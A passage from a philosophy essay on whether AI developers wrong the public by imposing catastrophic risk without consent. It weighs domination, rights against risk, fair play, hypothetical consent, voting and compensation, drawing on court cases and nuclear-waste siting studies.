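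In a 1974 case, developers built houses in breach of a covenant that gave the owners of a neighbouring estate control over building on the land. The judge refused to order the houses demolished, and the estate had lost no value, so ordinary damages would have been little or nothing. He instead awarded what the owners might reasonably have charged for permission, although they would not in fact have sold it. There was evidence that landowners in their position commonly asked for a third or a half of the development value. He gave them 5% of the developers' expected profit and called this the most that was fair. Since the estate had lost nothing, the developers kept 95% of the gain, the same proportion that the firm keeps when it pays the woman $12,000.

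A hypothetical fee is close to what Nozick meant by market compensation, but the courts don't try to discover what the actual parties would have agreed to. They assume a willing buyer and a willing seller who both behave reasonably, even though one of the actual parties would have refused. As a result, they give no weight to the refusal of someone who holds out for $20 million or of someone who sincerely wanted to be left alone.

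In *Morris-Garner*, the co-owner of a company that supported young people leaving care sold her half for £3.15 million and promised not to compete with it for three years. She and a former colleague competed anyway, through a new company whose shares they later sold for £12.8 million. The old company asked for the fee it could have charged to release them from their promises, and the lower courts agreed.

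The UK Supreme Court did not, and held that the company had to prove the business it had lost as best it could, even though that was hard to measure. A hypothetical fee is the proper measure for a broken contract only when the right at stake is itself a valuable asset, such as control over land, intellectual property or confidential information. Someone who infringes such a right has "taken something for nothing". A judge may also award a hypothetical fee in place of an injunction, as in the case of the houses. But it isn't enough that the wrongdoer acted deliberately or made a profit that the claimant wants to take from him.

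To claim a fee by analogy with these cases, the farmer would have to argue that freedom from a risk is an asset like a plot of land. The argument has some merit, because people sell permission to endanger them when they take a dangerous job for extra pay, and a developer who exposes the farmer to a risk gets something similar for nothing. But the court's examples all involve control over things that people buy and sell, and in *Lloyd v Google* (2021) it again linked these awards to commercially valuable rights over property.

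She might do better to ask for an injunction. A judge who thought AI too useful to stop could, in principle, refuse the injunction and award her a fee instead. But she would first have to show that exposing her to the risk was a legal wrong, and the Canadian judges in the lottery case held that creating a risk is not a wrong in itself.

Even a generous fee would not give someone the chance to refuse a risk already imposed on her. Ferguson changes Vrousalis's story of the woman in the pit so that the rescuer asks only for a fair price. He finds it hard to see how this could be exploitation, and concludes that exploitation requires unfairness. If so, a firm that endangered a woman without asking and then paid her a fair price would not be exploiting her either. But the woman in the pit could turn her rescuer down, whereas the woman who gets the firm's cheque can send it back only after she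 has been exposed to the risk.

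## Wrongs that are neither exploitation nor harm

Suppose the firm does send the cheque. It exposes a woman, Ruth, to a one-in-a-thousand risk of death without asking her, and pays her $30,000, when she would have accepted the risk for $10,000. She survives unhurt, is better off by her own estimate, and has received half the surplus. If she is still angry, her complaint must rest on something other than an injury or an unfair share.

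People who judge actions by adding up expected harms and benefits will think Ruth has no complaint. As *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, points out, this approach makes no moral distinction between taking a serious risk for some advantage and imposing the same risk on someone else for the same advantage. Most people do make that distinction, and several philosophers have tried to explain it. We can test their explanations on Ruth and on Clara, who bears the same risk and gets nothing. Clara's complaint is easy to explain because the firm has worsened her prospects, but Ruth's is harder.

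### Traps on the path

Oberdiek, who compares a risk to a trap on a path, would say that both women have lost some of their autonomy. He follows Joseph Raz, who holds that a person leads an autonomous life only if she has adequate options. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) describes another of Oberdiek's examples, in which every red car of a certain model explodes when used and the blue ones are safe. A buyer who wants a red one has fewer acceptable choices than she thinks.

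A reviewer for Jotwell (2013), an online journal about legal scholarship, wasn't persuaded, and wrote that to say risk "limits" options is "to speak metaphorically twice over". Steigleder objects in more detail, with the example of a workplace toxin that makes 25% of the workers severely ill because they have a hidden susceptibility. The others can breathe the air safely, so it isn't clear which of their options the toxin has removed. They may say that they couldn't know they were immune, but then they are objecting to the danger to their health, and the loss of options merely follows from it. Steigleder also points out that holes dug for repairs can close off part of a pavement without wronging anyone, as long as there are barriers and a safe way round. So the trap seems to be wrong because it is dangerous, not because it leaves people fewer routes.

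Oberdiek's later book, *Imposing risk* (2017), may answer part of this. According to Rowe, Oberdiek measures a risk by the evidence a reasonable person would use, which suggests that a worker who can't know he is immune does lose a safe option. According to a review of the book in Jotwell, he takes this approach because the objective probability of an accident varies enormously with how one describes the risk. But Rowe also reports that in the book a loss of safe options can count as a harm, although Oberdiek had earlier agreed that risks are not harms. If the book is right, Ruth and Clara do have a complaint about harm, though an unusual one.

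The comparison with traps also fits a global catastrophe badly. A walker who learns where the traps are can take a safe path around them. The farmer who has never been online faces the same danger from AI whether she plants maize or wheat. She still has all her old options, but each is now a little less safe.

Money causes a further difficulty, because even if the firm narrowed Ruth's options, $30,000 lets her do things she couldn't do before. Maria Paola Ferretti measures freedom by the options open to a person and, according to Maheshwari and Nyholm's *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022), suggests compensating people with new options. On that view, Clara has a complaint and Ruth apparently doesn't.

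Oberdiek also holds that someone who imposes a risk claims authority over another person's life, which gives a better answer in Ruth's case. The firm decided for Ruth that $30,000 was enough, and it would still have decided for her if it had paid ten times as much.

### A beta test in Arizona

Maheshwari and Nyholm point out that in many cases the people who impose a risk do have this authority, and they think that is the problem. In December 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, were slashing the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets, throwing rocks at them and waving guns. One of the cars had nearly hit the ten-year-old son of a Mr. O'Polka, whose wife complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test."

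In March 2020, cleaners at Amazon's offices in San Francisco complained that contractors had sent them without warning into rooms that people with Covid-19 had used. Amazon had taken great care to inform and protect its technical and finance staff. Ms. Carrion, who cleaned for Citigroup in similar conditions, said she would have stayed away if she had known.

Neither Ms. Carrion nor the O'Polkas were physically harmed. Ms. Carrion was paid wages, while the O'Polkas received no benefit except perhaps the prospect of better taxis. Maheshwari and Nyholm think all of them still suffered the same wrong, which they call *domination*.

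The idea of domination used here comes from republicanism, a theory of freedom unrelated to the US Republican Party, and mainly from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Republicans give the example of a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes. Nobody interferes with the slave, but he isn't free, because the master could change his mind. To dominate someone is to be able to interfere with her choices at will and with impunity, when she has no control over whether you do.

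According to Maheshwari and Nyholm, a dominating risk imposition involves dependency, arbitrariness and a difference in power. A swimming coach may expose his pupils to some danger, but he doesn't dominate them if they can easily find another coach. The people of Chandler couldn't move to another town so easily. Companies had moved their tests to Arizona from states like California to avoid stricter rules, and no law required anyone to consult the residents. The difference in power seems less essential than the other two conditions, since Maheshwari and Nyholm say that two drunk drivers who endanger each other may be equals and still dominate each other.

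This gives Ruth a complaint. The firm that sent her $30,000 could have sent her nothing, and it can expose her again next year on whatever terms it likes. Maheshwari and Nyholm say that people can remain dominated even after being compensated, because the money may leave them just as dependent. The $30,000 would pay for a lawyer, but Ruth would be helped more by having a part in the decision, or some way to contest it and hold the firm to account. Clara can make the same complaint, and can also object that she received no money.

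AI developers seem to dominate the public in this sense. The farmer can't expose OpenAI to anything comparable or move out of range, and she has little legal protection. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. If he means it, he is like the kind master. He might object that Anthropic doesn't act with impunity, since it can face lawsuits, regulation and loss of reputation, and its staff would die in the same catastrophe. Maheshwari and Nyholm can accept this, because they think domination comes in degrees.

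Vrousalis also builds his theory of exploitation on domination, but for Maheshwari and Nyholm, domination doesn't require anyone to profit or obey. A developer can therefore dominate the farmer without exploiting her.

Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that a risk can make an existing domination worse, or extend it to a new part of someone's life, such as her health. This is their answer to the objection that the relationship is at fault and the risk is only a symptom of it. Employers already have a good deal of power over cleaners, so on that view the wrong to Ms. Carrion may have lain in her job rather than in her exposure to the virus. The objection doesn't apply to the farmer's case, since OpenAI had no power over her until it could endanger her.

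Children are a bigger problem for Pettit's theory of domination, which he meant for relations between adults. Maheshwari and Nyholm admit that it doesn't obviously apply to babies or animals. A man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping dog does something wrong, but hardly because he takes away the dog's independence. An AI catastrophe would kill babies too, and if a developer wrongs them by risking their lives, it must be for some reason other than domination. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept this, because they allow that different risks may be wrong for different reasons.

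On their theory, power is objectionable even when nobody uses it. A company that could build a dangerous system whenever it liked, but chose not to, would still dominate the people it might have endangered. So a developer couldn't fully answer the farmer's complaint by stopping voluntarily.

### Used or ignored

Mr. O'Polka also said he had heard that the cars needed real-world experience, and that he didn't want to be "their real-world mistake". Kant held that we must never treat people merely as a means, and Google arguably did this to the people of Chandler. A car can't learn to avoid pedestrians on an empty street, so the test would have lost much of its value if everyone had moved away.

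The farmer can't say that developers use her in this way, because they learn nothing from her presence. Where the accusation succeeds, it may be a kind of exploitation charge rather than an alternative to one. Vrousalis lists theories about treating people as mere means among the respect-based theories of exploitation.

Ignoring people is different from using them. Suppose a hunter fires into a thicket without checking whether anyone is in it. He isn't using the people who might be there, and he would be relieved to learn that there were none. He is at fault because he acts as if he already knew the thicket was empty. Kant thought we must treat people as ends, in addition to not using them merely as means. Steigleder, who borrows from Kant, says each person is a strict limit on what others may do, and the hunter ignores that limit. A person whom others use may want them to leave her out of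 their plans, but that wouldn't help a person whom they ignore, who wants to be taken into account.

Clara can complain that the firm ignored her, but Ruth can't quite, because the firm paid her three times what the risk was worth to her. It took Ruth's interests seriously and disregarded only her right to decide. AI developers don't ignore the danger to the public either, since they describe it at length and spend money on reducing it. Anyone who accuses them of disregard must mean either that they give other people's safety too little weight or that they don't let other people decide. Developers could correct the first by taking more precautions, but the second is very close to domination.

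Snyder (2024), in *Exploitation without Fairness*, connects respect with exploitation in another way. He thinks theories about fair shares can't easily explain why the cases people call exploitative so often involve deprivation and injustice. In his view, we have general duties to help others and to promote just institutions, and our connections with particular people and institutions make these duties more specific. A factory owner, for example, might owe more help to his own hungry workers than to equally hungry strangers. Snyder holds that we exploit people when we benefit ourselves instead of doing what these duties require.

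By this definition, AI developers could be exploiters even though they made no bargain with the public. The removal test would also matter less, since an exploiter could benefit from neglecting a duty and not only from the victim's labour or property. A developer that fought a much-needed safety law to sell its product sooner would be a fairly clear example.

The farmer's case is less clear, because her only connection with OpenAI may be the danger itself. If that is enough to give OpenAI a duty to her, then the basic wrong is endangering her without justification, and it becomes exploitation because OpenAI benefits. Ruth's case is even harder to fit into Snyder's theory, because the firm benefited but hardly neglected her welfare by leaving her $20,000 better off. The theory may therefore turn Clara's complaint into one of exploitation without explaining Ruth's.

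### A good enough reason

Steigleder thinks every person has a right that others not expose her to a risk of significant harm without sufficient reason.

Steigleder derives this from ordinary rights. If Jones has a right that Smith not injure him, Smith can't be free to risk injuring him for no reason. Suppose the two men find a pistol on a table and neither knows whether it is loaded. On a whim, Smith aims at Jones and pulls the trigger, but the magazine is empty. Jones was never in danger. Smith still shouldn't have done it, because a reasonable person would have assumed that the pistol might be loaded. Steigleder can therefore explain the wrong without first deciding whether a risk is itself a harm.

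He accepts three kinds of reason for imposing a serious risk:

1. The people exposed have agreed to it.
2. Somebody's more important right is at stake, as when a rescuer endangers a stranger's property to save a life.
3. The risk belongs to a practice that protects everyone from greater risks, and no safer practice could do so.

Saving $50,000 isn't on the list, so the firm wrongs Clara. It also wrongs Ruth, even though it paid her. Steigleder would let a worker accept a dangerous job for extra money if he understood the risk and chose freely, the employer had taken all possible safety measures, and his family could count on support if he were killed or seriously injured. The extra money matters in that case because it is part of an agreement. Ruth didn't agree to the risk, and her cheque shows at most that she might have.

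### A driver who owes everyone a cent

A right against risk can easily forbid too much. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and someone who throws a frisbee in a park may hit a passer-by. If imposing such risks violated rights, ordinary life would have to stop. Philosophers call this the *paralysis problem*, and it is the main objection to any general right against risk.

Compensating everyone exposed to a risk would not solve the problem. According to Steigleder, David McCarthy accepts that every imposed risk infringes a right, but thinks this needn't have absurd consequences if the rights aren't absolute. A driver could then infringe people's rights and compensate them. Suppose he exposes each of 500 pedestrians to a one-in-a-billion risk of death on his way to work. At $10 million per expected death, he owes each of them one cent. He can afford the $5 total, but finding all 500 people might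 take him the rest of the day.

Maheshwari and Nyholm face the problem too, since the passer-by is at the mercy of whoever has the frisbee. They reply that everyday risks may involve a little domination, but the benefits of letting people drive or play in the park often outweigh it. This reply is in tension with their claim elsewhere that domination is likely to make a risk impermissible whatever the benefits. AI developers could also make the same argument, because the benefits of AI may be far larger than those of frisbee.

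The view that people have a right only against risks above a certain size faces two objections. A man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping friend with a million-chambered gun imposes a very small risk, but he still shouldn't do it. Small risks also add up. If a thousand firms each expose Clara to a one-in-a-million risk, she bears about the same total risk as if one firm exposed her to a one-in-a-thousand risk.

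A threshold for each person's risk also doesn't account for how many people share the danger. The lowest of the tournament forecasts implies that each person has roughly a one-in-100,000 chance of dying. A plausible threshold might permit that risk, even though the forecast also implies 80,000 expected deaths.

Steigleder avoids this result because he doesn't rely on probability alone. He thinks people have a right to impose some risks, which he calls *F-risks* (for freedom), because a general ban would restrict people too much. These are mainly risks of minor harm, risks of damage one can make good, and dangers one can control well enough to be sufficiently sure nothing will happen. A man with a heavy cold needn't always shut himself away from his family. A woman may drink coffee over a borrowed book if she can afford a new copy, but not if the book is a first edition that the author dedicated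 to the owner's grandfather.

All other risks are *W-risks* (for well-being), and nobody may impose them without one of the reasons on Steigleder's list. He counts careful driving as an F-risk, though he admits that this is controversial, and careful drivers do sometimes kill people. A danger that could harm a great many people at once is a W-risk even if it seems controllable. So Amodei's belief that careful developers can build AI safely wouldn't be enough to permit them to build it, because they would also need a sufficient reason.

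### Risks that work to one's advantage

Fletcher proposed his rule about reciprocal risks for lawsuits, but it also suggests that driving is permissible because drivers endanger one another about equally. Steigleder objects that some pedestrians and cyclists don't drive. We could instead add up all the different risks that people impose on each other, but he thinks it is difficult to tell whether they balance. Also, two drunk drivers who endanger each other equally both act wrongly. Reciprocity may explain why OpenAI can't complain much about the risk from Anthropic, but neither company can use it to answer the farmer's complaint.

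The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks everyone starts with a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override it if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. The risks people impose on each other don't have to match. A woman who never drives is endangered by traffic, but she gains from the system it belongs to because lorries bring her food and she can call an ambulance.

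AI developers would have to show this for each person they expose. Showing that fewer people would die overall would not be enough for the grandson in the earlier example, whose own chance of dying within ten years tripled. The developers would have a stronger case if they counted years of life, as Bostrom does, because the grandson might gain on that measure. Someone who bears the danger and never receives any benefit doesn't gain on any measure, so Hansson's condition is not met for her.

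The developers could reply that AI is part of a larger system, modern technology, which has benefited nearly everyone. But a good system doesn't justify everything people do within it. Steigleder makes this point about finance. Even if a market economy needs financial markets, and these inevitably endanger bystanders, it doesn't follow that traders may impose any risk they like.

The system also seems inequitable. Steigleder thinks that when a practice endangers everyone for everyone's benefit, society should act as an insurer for those who turn out to be unlucky, and those who gain most should contribute most. Societies can do this for road accidents but not for extinction. The developers' shareholders also stand to gain much more than the farmer, though they face a similar danger.

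The developers' best defence is that authoritarian states might otherwise build the technology first, as Amodei fears. Steigleder allows people to impose a serious risk if nothing safer would protect everyone from a greater one, so this threat could justify the developers' risk if it is real. He also recommends erring towards too much precaution against catastrophes, unless the precautions could themselves cause one. Amodei objects to a halt for a similar reason. But Amodei's argument would justify only the risk that remained after every worthwhile precaution, and it would fail if governments could prevent both dangers by agreement.

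Suppose Amodei is right and the benefits reach everyone. The developers might then respect Steigleder's right and satisfy Hansson's condition. Maheshwari and Nyholm would also require that the system not involve domination. The developers would fail that requirement, because they judge for themselves whether their reasons are good enough. The farmer could agree with all their reasons and still object that she had no way to reject them. If the reasons are bad, the developers also violate the rights of everyone they expose to the risk, including babies too young to want a say.

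## Whether taking a share of the benefits amounts to agreeing

Developers might answer that much of the public has already accepted AI. OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, and nobody makes them use it. If taking a technology's benefits counts as agreeing to its dangers, exposing these people to a risk is a *quasi-transaction*, an imposition we can treat as an exchange because they got something in return. Developers could add that everyone else would agree if asked, or that governments can agree on their behalf.

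### Your turn at the microphone

In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed that people can owe something to a joint enterprise without having promised anything. He argued that when a group restricts its members' liberty under shared rules, those who benefit owe the members similar restraint. Philosophers call this the principle of fair play.

Nozick attacked the principle of fairness with an example. Your 364 neighbours find a public address system and decide to broadcast entertainment over it, with each adult taking a day to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. They assign you a day too. You sometimes open your window and enjoy listening. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you may refuse, since you might prefer having no broadcasts to giving up a day for a year of them. In another of his examples, a group thrusts books into people's houses and then wants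 payment.

Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, replies that Nozick overlooks the difference between accepting a benefit and merely receiving it. If a mad doctor kidnaps a man and injects him with a drug that makes him stronger and cleverer, the man has received a benefit but hasn't accepted it. According to Simmons, a person accepts a benefit only by trying to get it and succeeding, or by taking it willingly and knowingly.

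The difference between accepting a benefit and consenting to a scheme is easiest to see with benefits that are "readily available", meaning that people can avoid them without inconvenience. Simmons imagines a neighbourhood that digs a well because its tap water has turned yellow. Jones angrily refuses to contribute, but then takes water from the well every night. Simmons thinks Jones now owes his neighbours a share of the work, even though he never consented to the scheme.

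Other benefits are "open", meaning that avoiding them takes considerable trouble, like sitting indoors with the windows shut to escape the broadcasts. Simmons thinks someone accepts an open benefit only if she knows where it comes from, doesn't feel that others have forced it on her, and considers it worth what she must do in return. Most people who receive open benefits don't meet these conditions, so they have no obligation under the principle.

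### What the users have accepted

ChatGPT is readily available in Simmons's sense, because no one has to use it. A student who asks it to check her essay has therefore accepted a benefit. If she owes OpenAI anything in return, she presumably pays it with her subscription.

The developers' argument works only if she has given up much more than that. Suppose that digging the well had cracked the walls of Jones's house, and that he drinks the water because the well is there anyway. He should pay for the water, but he can still complain about his walls, because they would be cracked whether or not he drank.

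The student is in much the same position. If she stops using ChatGPT tomorrow, her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe will stay practically the same, so using it shows only that she likes having it. An airline passenger who boards also shows that she accepts the danger of the flight, because she could have avoided it by staying at home. Even if OpenAI put a warning about extinction in its terms of use and made the student tick a box, ticking it wouldn't show that she accepted the risk, since she would face the same danger if she refused.

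Her use of the product still matters somewhat morally, because subscriptions pay for development. If she knows about the danger, she is knowingly helping to fund it. That may weaken her complaint, but people can contribute to a danger without agreeing that others may expose them to it. A user comes closest to agreeing if she understands the danger and would choose AI with all its risks over no AI. OpenAI can't tell from its user count how many such users it has.

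The 1.2 billion are also only about 15% of the world's population. Some of the rest use ChatGPT in other weeks or use a rival product, but a great many use no such product at all. These people may still receive open benefits from AI, such as cheaper goods. Simmons describes a man in a similar position, Willie, who enjoys living in a tidy neighbourhood but would rather have an ugly one than spend his weekends gardening. Willie's neighbours call him a free-rider, and Simmons admits that many people would agree, but he concludes that Willie owes his neighbours no work. There is even less reason to think that the farmer who has never been online owes anything, because she may not know that AI has benefited her.

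### Goods that everyone needs

Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, thinks Nozick made his case easier by choosing benefits of little value, such as funny stories over a loudspeaker. Klosko considers instead goods that people can't live acceptably without: physical security, protection from a hostile environment and the satisfaction of basic bodily needs. He argues that a scheme providing such goods can create obligations even for people who never accepted the goods, as long as the goods are worth what each person has to contribute and the scheme divides benefits and burdens fairly.

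He makes this argument only for goods that nobody can withhold from particular people, such as national defence. For other goods, he agrees that people incur obligations only if they choose to accept the goods. OpenAI can withhold ChatGPT from anyone who doesn't pay, so his argument doesn't cover it. New medicines matter far more than ChatGPT, but a clinic can withhold those too.

Security is a better candidate. If Amodei is right that careful companies protect everyone from authoritarian states with powerful AI, the farmer gets something like national defence whether she wants it or not. Many people think a country under attack may conscript its citizens into dangerous service, so we can't rule out that an unrequested benefit could oblige someone to bear a risk of death.

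But the farmer would be accepting danger in exchange for security, so the arrangement is worthwhile only if it leaves her safer overall. Klosko's condition about fair burdens would also be difficult to meet, because the developers' investors are hoping to get rich. The schemes he has in mind rely on sacrifices by many people, who can reasonably resent anyone who won't do the same.

Many people claim not to want what the state gives them. Klosko, in *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, argues that refusing a public good has different implications from refusing a good that one can actually go without. Koltonski (2016), in *The Principle of Fairness, Political Duties, and the Benefit Proviso Mistake*, goes further, arguing that someone can have a duty to share a scheme's burdens even if she loses by it overall. If so, the grandson whose chance of dying tripled under the imaginary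 AI programme can't rule out such a duty just by pointing to his loss, but he can still ask who was entitled to decide that his share of the burden would be a risk of death.

### Shoes that somebody else has cleaned

Courts mostly agree with Nozick that people don't owe payment for benefits they didn't request. In an English case of 1856, the judge asked what a man can do except put on his shoes after somebody else has cleaned them. American law lets people treat unordered goods that a company mails them as a gift, a rule that covers Nozick's example of books thrust on people.

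Some exceptions fall under *quasi-contract*, a duty to pay that the law creates as if the parties had made a contract. In *Cotnam v. Wisdom* (1907), surgeons in Arkansas operated on a man who had been thrown from a streetcar, and he died without regaining consciousness. The state's supreme court held that they could claim a reasonable fee from his estate, although he had not asked for their help.

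Even this exception wouldn't establish consent to the risks AI developers impose. The estate owed the surgeons money for the operation, but if the surgeons had also been driving the streetcar, the operation would hardly have settled the family's complaint about the accident. Similarly, a farmer might conceivably owe a developer money for curing her malaria, but the cure would not show that she had agreed to be endangered.

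### What she would have said

The surgeons had no way to ask their patient, and he would presumably have agreed. A developer might likewise say that the public would accept the risk if people understood what AI could do for them.

Political philosophers have often put weight on hypothetical agreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* compares how John Rawls and Nozick treat them. Both deny that a larger gain to one person simply makes up for another's loss. Rawls judges principles for society by whether everyone would agree to them in suitable circumstances. Nozick thinks we can see, without asking what anyone would agree to, that it is wrong to sacrifice one person for others. On his view, a boxer gives up a right when he actually agrees to a match, not when he merely would have agreed if asked.

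Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls in 1973 that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose a man would have sold his painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know it was valuable, but found out what it was worth on Tuesday. Nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that he would have agreed on Monday. Dworkin allowed that a hypothetical agreement might help to show that an arrangement is fair, but then the fairness would justify the arrangement and the agreement would add nothing.

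In 2017 the philosopher David Enoch defended a limited role for hypothetical consent. He thinks people value two things under the name of autonomy. One is *sovereignty*, or having the final say over one's own affairs, which requires actual consent. The other is *non-alienation*, or living in a way that fits one's own deep commitments. Suppose an unconscious woman needs a blood transfusion that her religion forbids. It matters that she would have refused, even if the transfusion would be good for her health. If she is awake, however, the surgeon has to ask her, no matter how sure he is of the answer.

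Ruth, who received $30,000 for a risk she would have taken for $10,000, has little basis for a complaint about non-alienation, since the risk suited her own preferences. But she was awake, and the firm could have telephoned to ask for her consent. She might have wanted to know more about the danger, held out for $40,000, taken a week to think, or refused without a good reason. The firm took these options away by predicting her answer instead of asking for it, even if the prediction was right.

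Most of the people whom AI endangers are conscious and could say whether they consent. Asking them would be extremely slow and expensive, but it is possible. Hypothetical consent is easier to justify for babies, who cannot answer.

### Two per cent

It is also doubtful that the public would agree. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's idea of a *Faust parameter*, the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, because he thinks humanity faces plenty of other threats and AI might save us from them. Häggström doesn't reveal his, but he puts the current risk well into double digits, which would be too high even for Aaronson. The grandmother in the earlier example might reasonably accept far more than 2% and her grandson far less, so no single answer about whether people would agree covers them both.

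Opinion surveys do little to support the developers' case. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 16% were more excited than concerned, and most of the others felt both equally. In a Gallup survey that year, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development.

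Neither survey measured whether people would accept a particular chance of catastrophe in return for particular benefits, so the surveys don't show that a majority would refuse. More information might also change people's answers in either direction. But a developer who says the public would agree is making a claim about billions of people, and these surveys don't support it.

### One refusal in a million

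If the developers did ask everyone, they would face a dilemma that Häggström takes from Hansson. If everyone had a veto and only one person in a million objected to advanced AI, 8,000 people could each prevent it. But Hansson wouldn't call anything weaker than a veto informed consent, because a weaker rule "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

Informed consent works in medicine because a patient who refuses an operation decides mainly about his own body. Someone who vetoes AI also decides for everybody who wanted the new medicines. The grandson could avoid the danger only by leaving his grandmother with her 40% chance of dying. Häggström would settle for a democratic vote instead. He thinks the developers would need one even without a danger of extinction, because he expects successful AI to upset every part of the labour market and transform society.

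A vote gives a different kind of permission from consent. People who vote against a risk and lose have refused it, but they will bear it anyway. They can't complain, however, as the farmer did about domination, that somebody decided for them without giving them a voice. A vote seems a good enough basis for many public decisions, including where to build roads that will certainly kill some people. It is less obviously good enough for a risk of killing everyone, but it would be a great improvement on a decision by a few companies.

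The vote would have to include the people who would bear the risk. Häggström thinks the closest analogy may be geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate, and he points to a 2016 discussion by the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong of what consent could mean there. Suppose 90% of a country's voters approve a referendum on spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. If the particles shift the rains in another country, farmers there can object that they had no vote.

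OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, and the United States has about 4% of the world's people. Even an ideal American election about AI would leave out the other 96%. Governments could agree by treaty, which would give the farmer some say if she can vote her own government out. Many people cannot vote theirs out, and children have no vote anywhere. If every government had to sign, a single one could block the project, which is Hansson's dilemma with countries in place of individuals.

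### Money for a Swiss village

Democracies sometimes ask a community to accept a danger for the benefit of others, and nuclear waste is a well-studied example. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee had interviewers ask people near a possible site in Switzerland whether they would accept a repository in their community, then ask the same people whether they would accept it if the Swiss parliament compensated every resident.

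According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about the research, support for taking the waste fell from 50.8% to 24.6% among 305 residents when the offer included money. In another survey, of 206 residents, it fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The amount, which went as high as $8,700 per person, made no difference. So at least about 80 people in the first survey would have taken the waste for nothing but turned it down when it came with a payment.

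Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, explain this with a model in which each resident chooses the level of support *S* that maximises

*p*(*S*)[*B* − *C* + *E*] + *D*(*E*, *S*) − *K*(*S*).

Here *p*(*S*) is the chance that the community gets the facility, *B* and *C* are the facility's benefits and costs to the resident, *E* is the payment, *K* is the cost to her of giving support, and *D* is the satisfaction of supporting the facility for its own sake, for instance out of civic duty. A payment makes the first term larger, so economists normally expect it to increase support. But it can make *D* smaller, because someone who is glad to do her duty may feel differently about doing it for money. If *D* falls by more than the first term rises, support falls, which economists call *crowding out*. A simpler explanation for a fall in support is that a large payment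 makes people suspect a large danger.

On either explanation, the result is a problem for anyone who infers agreement from a price. Many of these residents would have accepted the risk for nothing but not with money on top, even though it seems obvious that a woman who would accept a risk for nothing would also accept it with $10,000. A firm that sent a cheque without asking could have made willing residents unwilling and never found out. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee discovered the effect because the residents could tell the interviewers no.

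This is limited evidence about AI. The residents were answering a survey, and people may behave differently when the money is real. They also had a civic reason to accept the waste, which came from their own country's power stations and had to go somewhere. The farmer has no such reason to accept a risk from OpenAI, so there may be no civic motive for a payment to crowd out.

Later research is also more favourable to payment. *Nuclear Waste in My Backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2022) used a randomised choice experiment to evaluate a scheme that combines economic incentives with a local referendum, and found that it could overcome local opposition to a repository. This doesn't exactly contradict the earlier result, because the experiment tested money together with a vote. Perhaps an offer feels less like a bribe to people who can vote it down.

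Money may not be the main reason people accept a repository. gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* (2024) reports that majorities across Switzerland and in the region of the proposed site were willing to have a repository in their own area. Only a minority expected the host region to benefit economically, but clear majorities trusted the experts and authorities to solve the problem. Nagra, the organisation responsible for storing the waste, commissioned the survey, so it had an interest in the answer. The willing respondents also had less power than the people surveyed in 1993, because a new law abolished the cantons' veto over such sites after voters in the canton of Nidwalden rejected a repository in 1995 and again in 2002.

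The Swedish municipality of Östhammar agreed to host a permanent nuclear waste repository on the condition that its people could veto any extension, according to Swissinfo's *Will nuclear waste ever be as welcome in Switzerland*. The mayor, who was critical of nuclear power, thought that if Sweden built new power stations, some other place should take their waste.

A condition like that would matter even more for AI, because developers keep releasing new models. Häggström warns that a company that considers a 2% risk acceptable for one model will presumably consider it acceptable for the next, and so will its rivals. If every release carried a separate 2% chance of extinction, humanity would have less than a 50% chance of surviving 35 releases. Someone who knowingly accepted the risk from the first release could consistently refuse the risk from the second.

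## What paying the exposed can and cannot justify

A developer might concede that nobody agreed to the risk and offer compensation instead. If a man breaks your window without permission and pays for a new one, you may have no complaint left. AI companies and politicians have begun to propose giving the public a share of the industry's wealth, and one might see this as payment for the danger.

### The bully who always pays

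In *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, Hayenhjelm argues that compensation can sometimes repair a wrong afterwards, but can't justify one in advance by making the act permissible for anyone ready to pay.

Suppose Olsson steals Anderson's bicycle and later gives him a new one. The new bicycle makes up for the loss but not for the wrong, since Anderson could have lost the old one in a flood and had no complaint against anybody. To right the wrong as well, Olsson's gift has to express regret, and he has to intend to leave Anderson's property alone from now on. Hayenhjelm thinks the gift can do this even without a spoken apology, if a well-informed onlooker would see it as a genuine attempt at repair.

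A bully who hits the same boy every week and fully compensates him each time clearly regrets nothing. His payments are, in a phrase Hayenhjelm takes from the philosopher Peter Railton, "nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends".

Someone who offers to pay before acting isn't making amends, because amends require regret and he can't sincerely regret something he still intends to do. If his offer persuades people to agree, it is their agreement, not the payment, that justifies the act. So a company that shared the profits from one AI model while training a more dangerous one would not be making amends for the risk, however generous the share.

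Payment in advance can still make a risk fairer. Hayenhjelm imagines that everyone agrees a nuclear power plant is worth having, although some people must live next to it. The others can pay these neighbours extra, regret that the burden fell on them, and make sure the next burden falls elsewhere. But this works only because everyone has already accepted the plant.

### Jeb's arm

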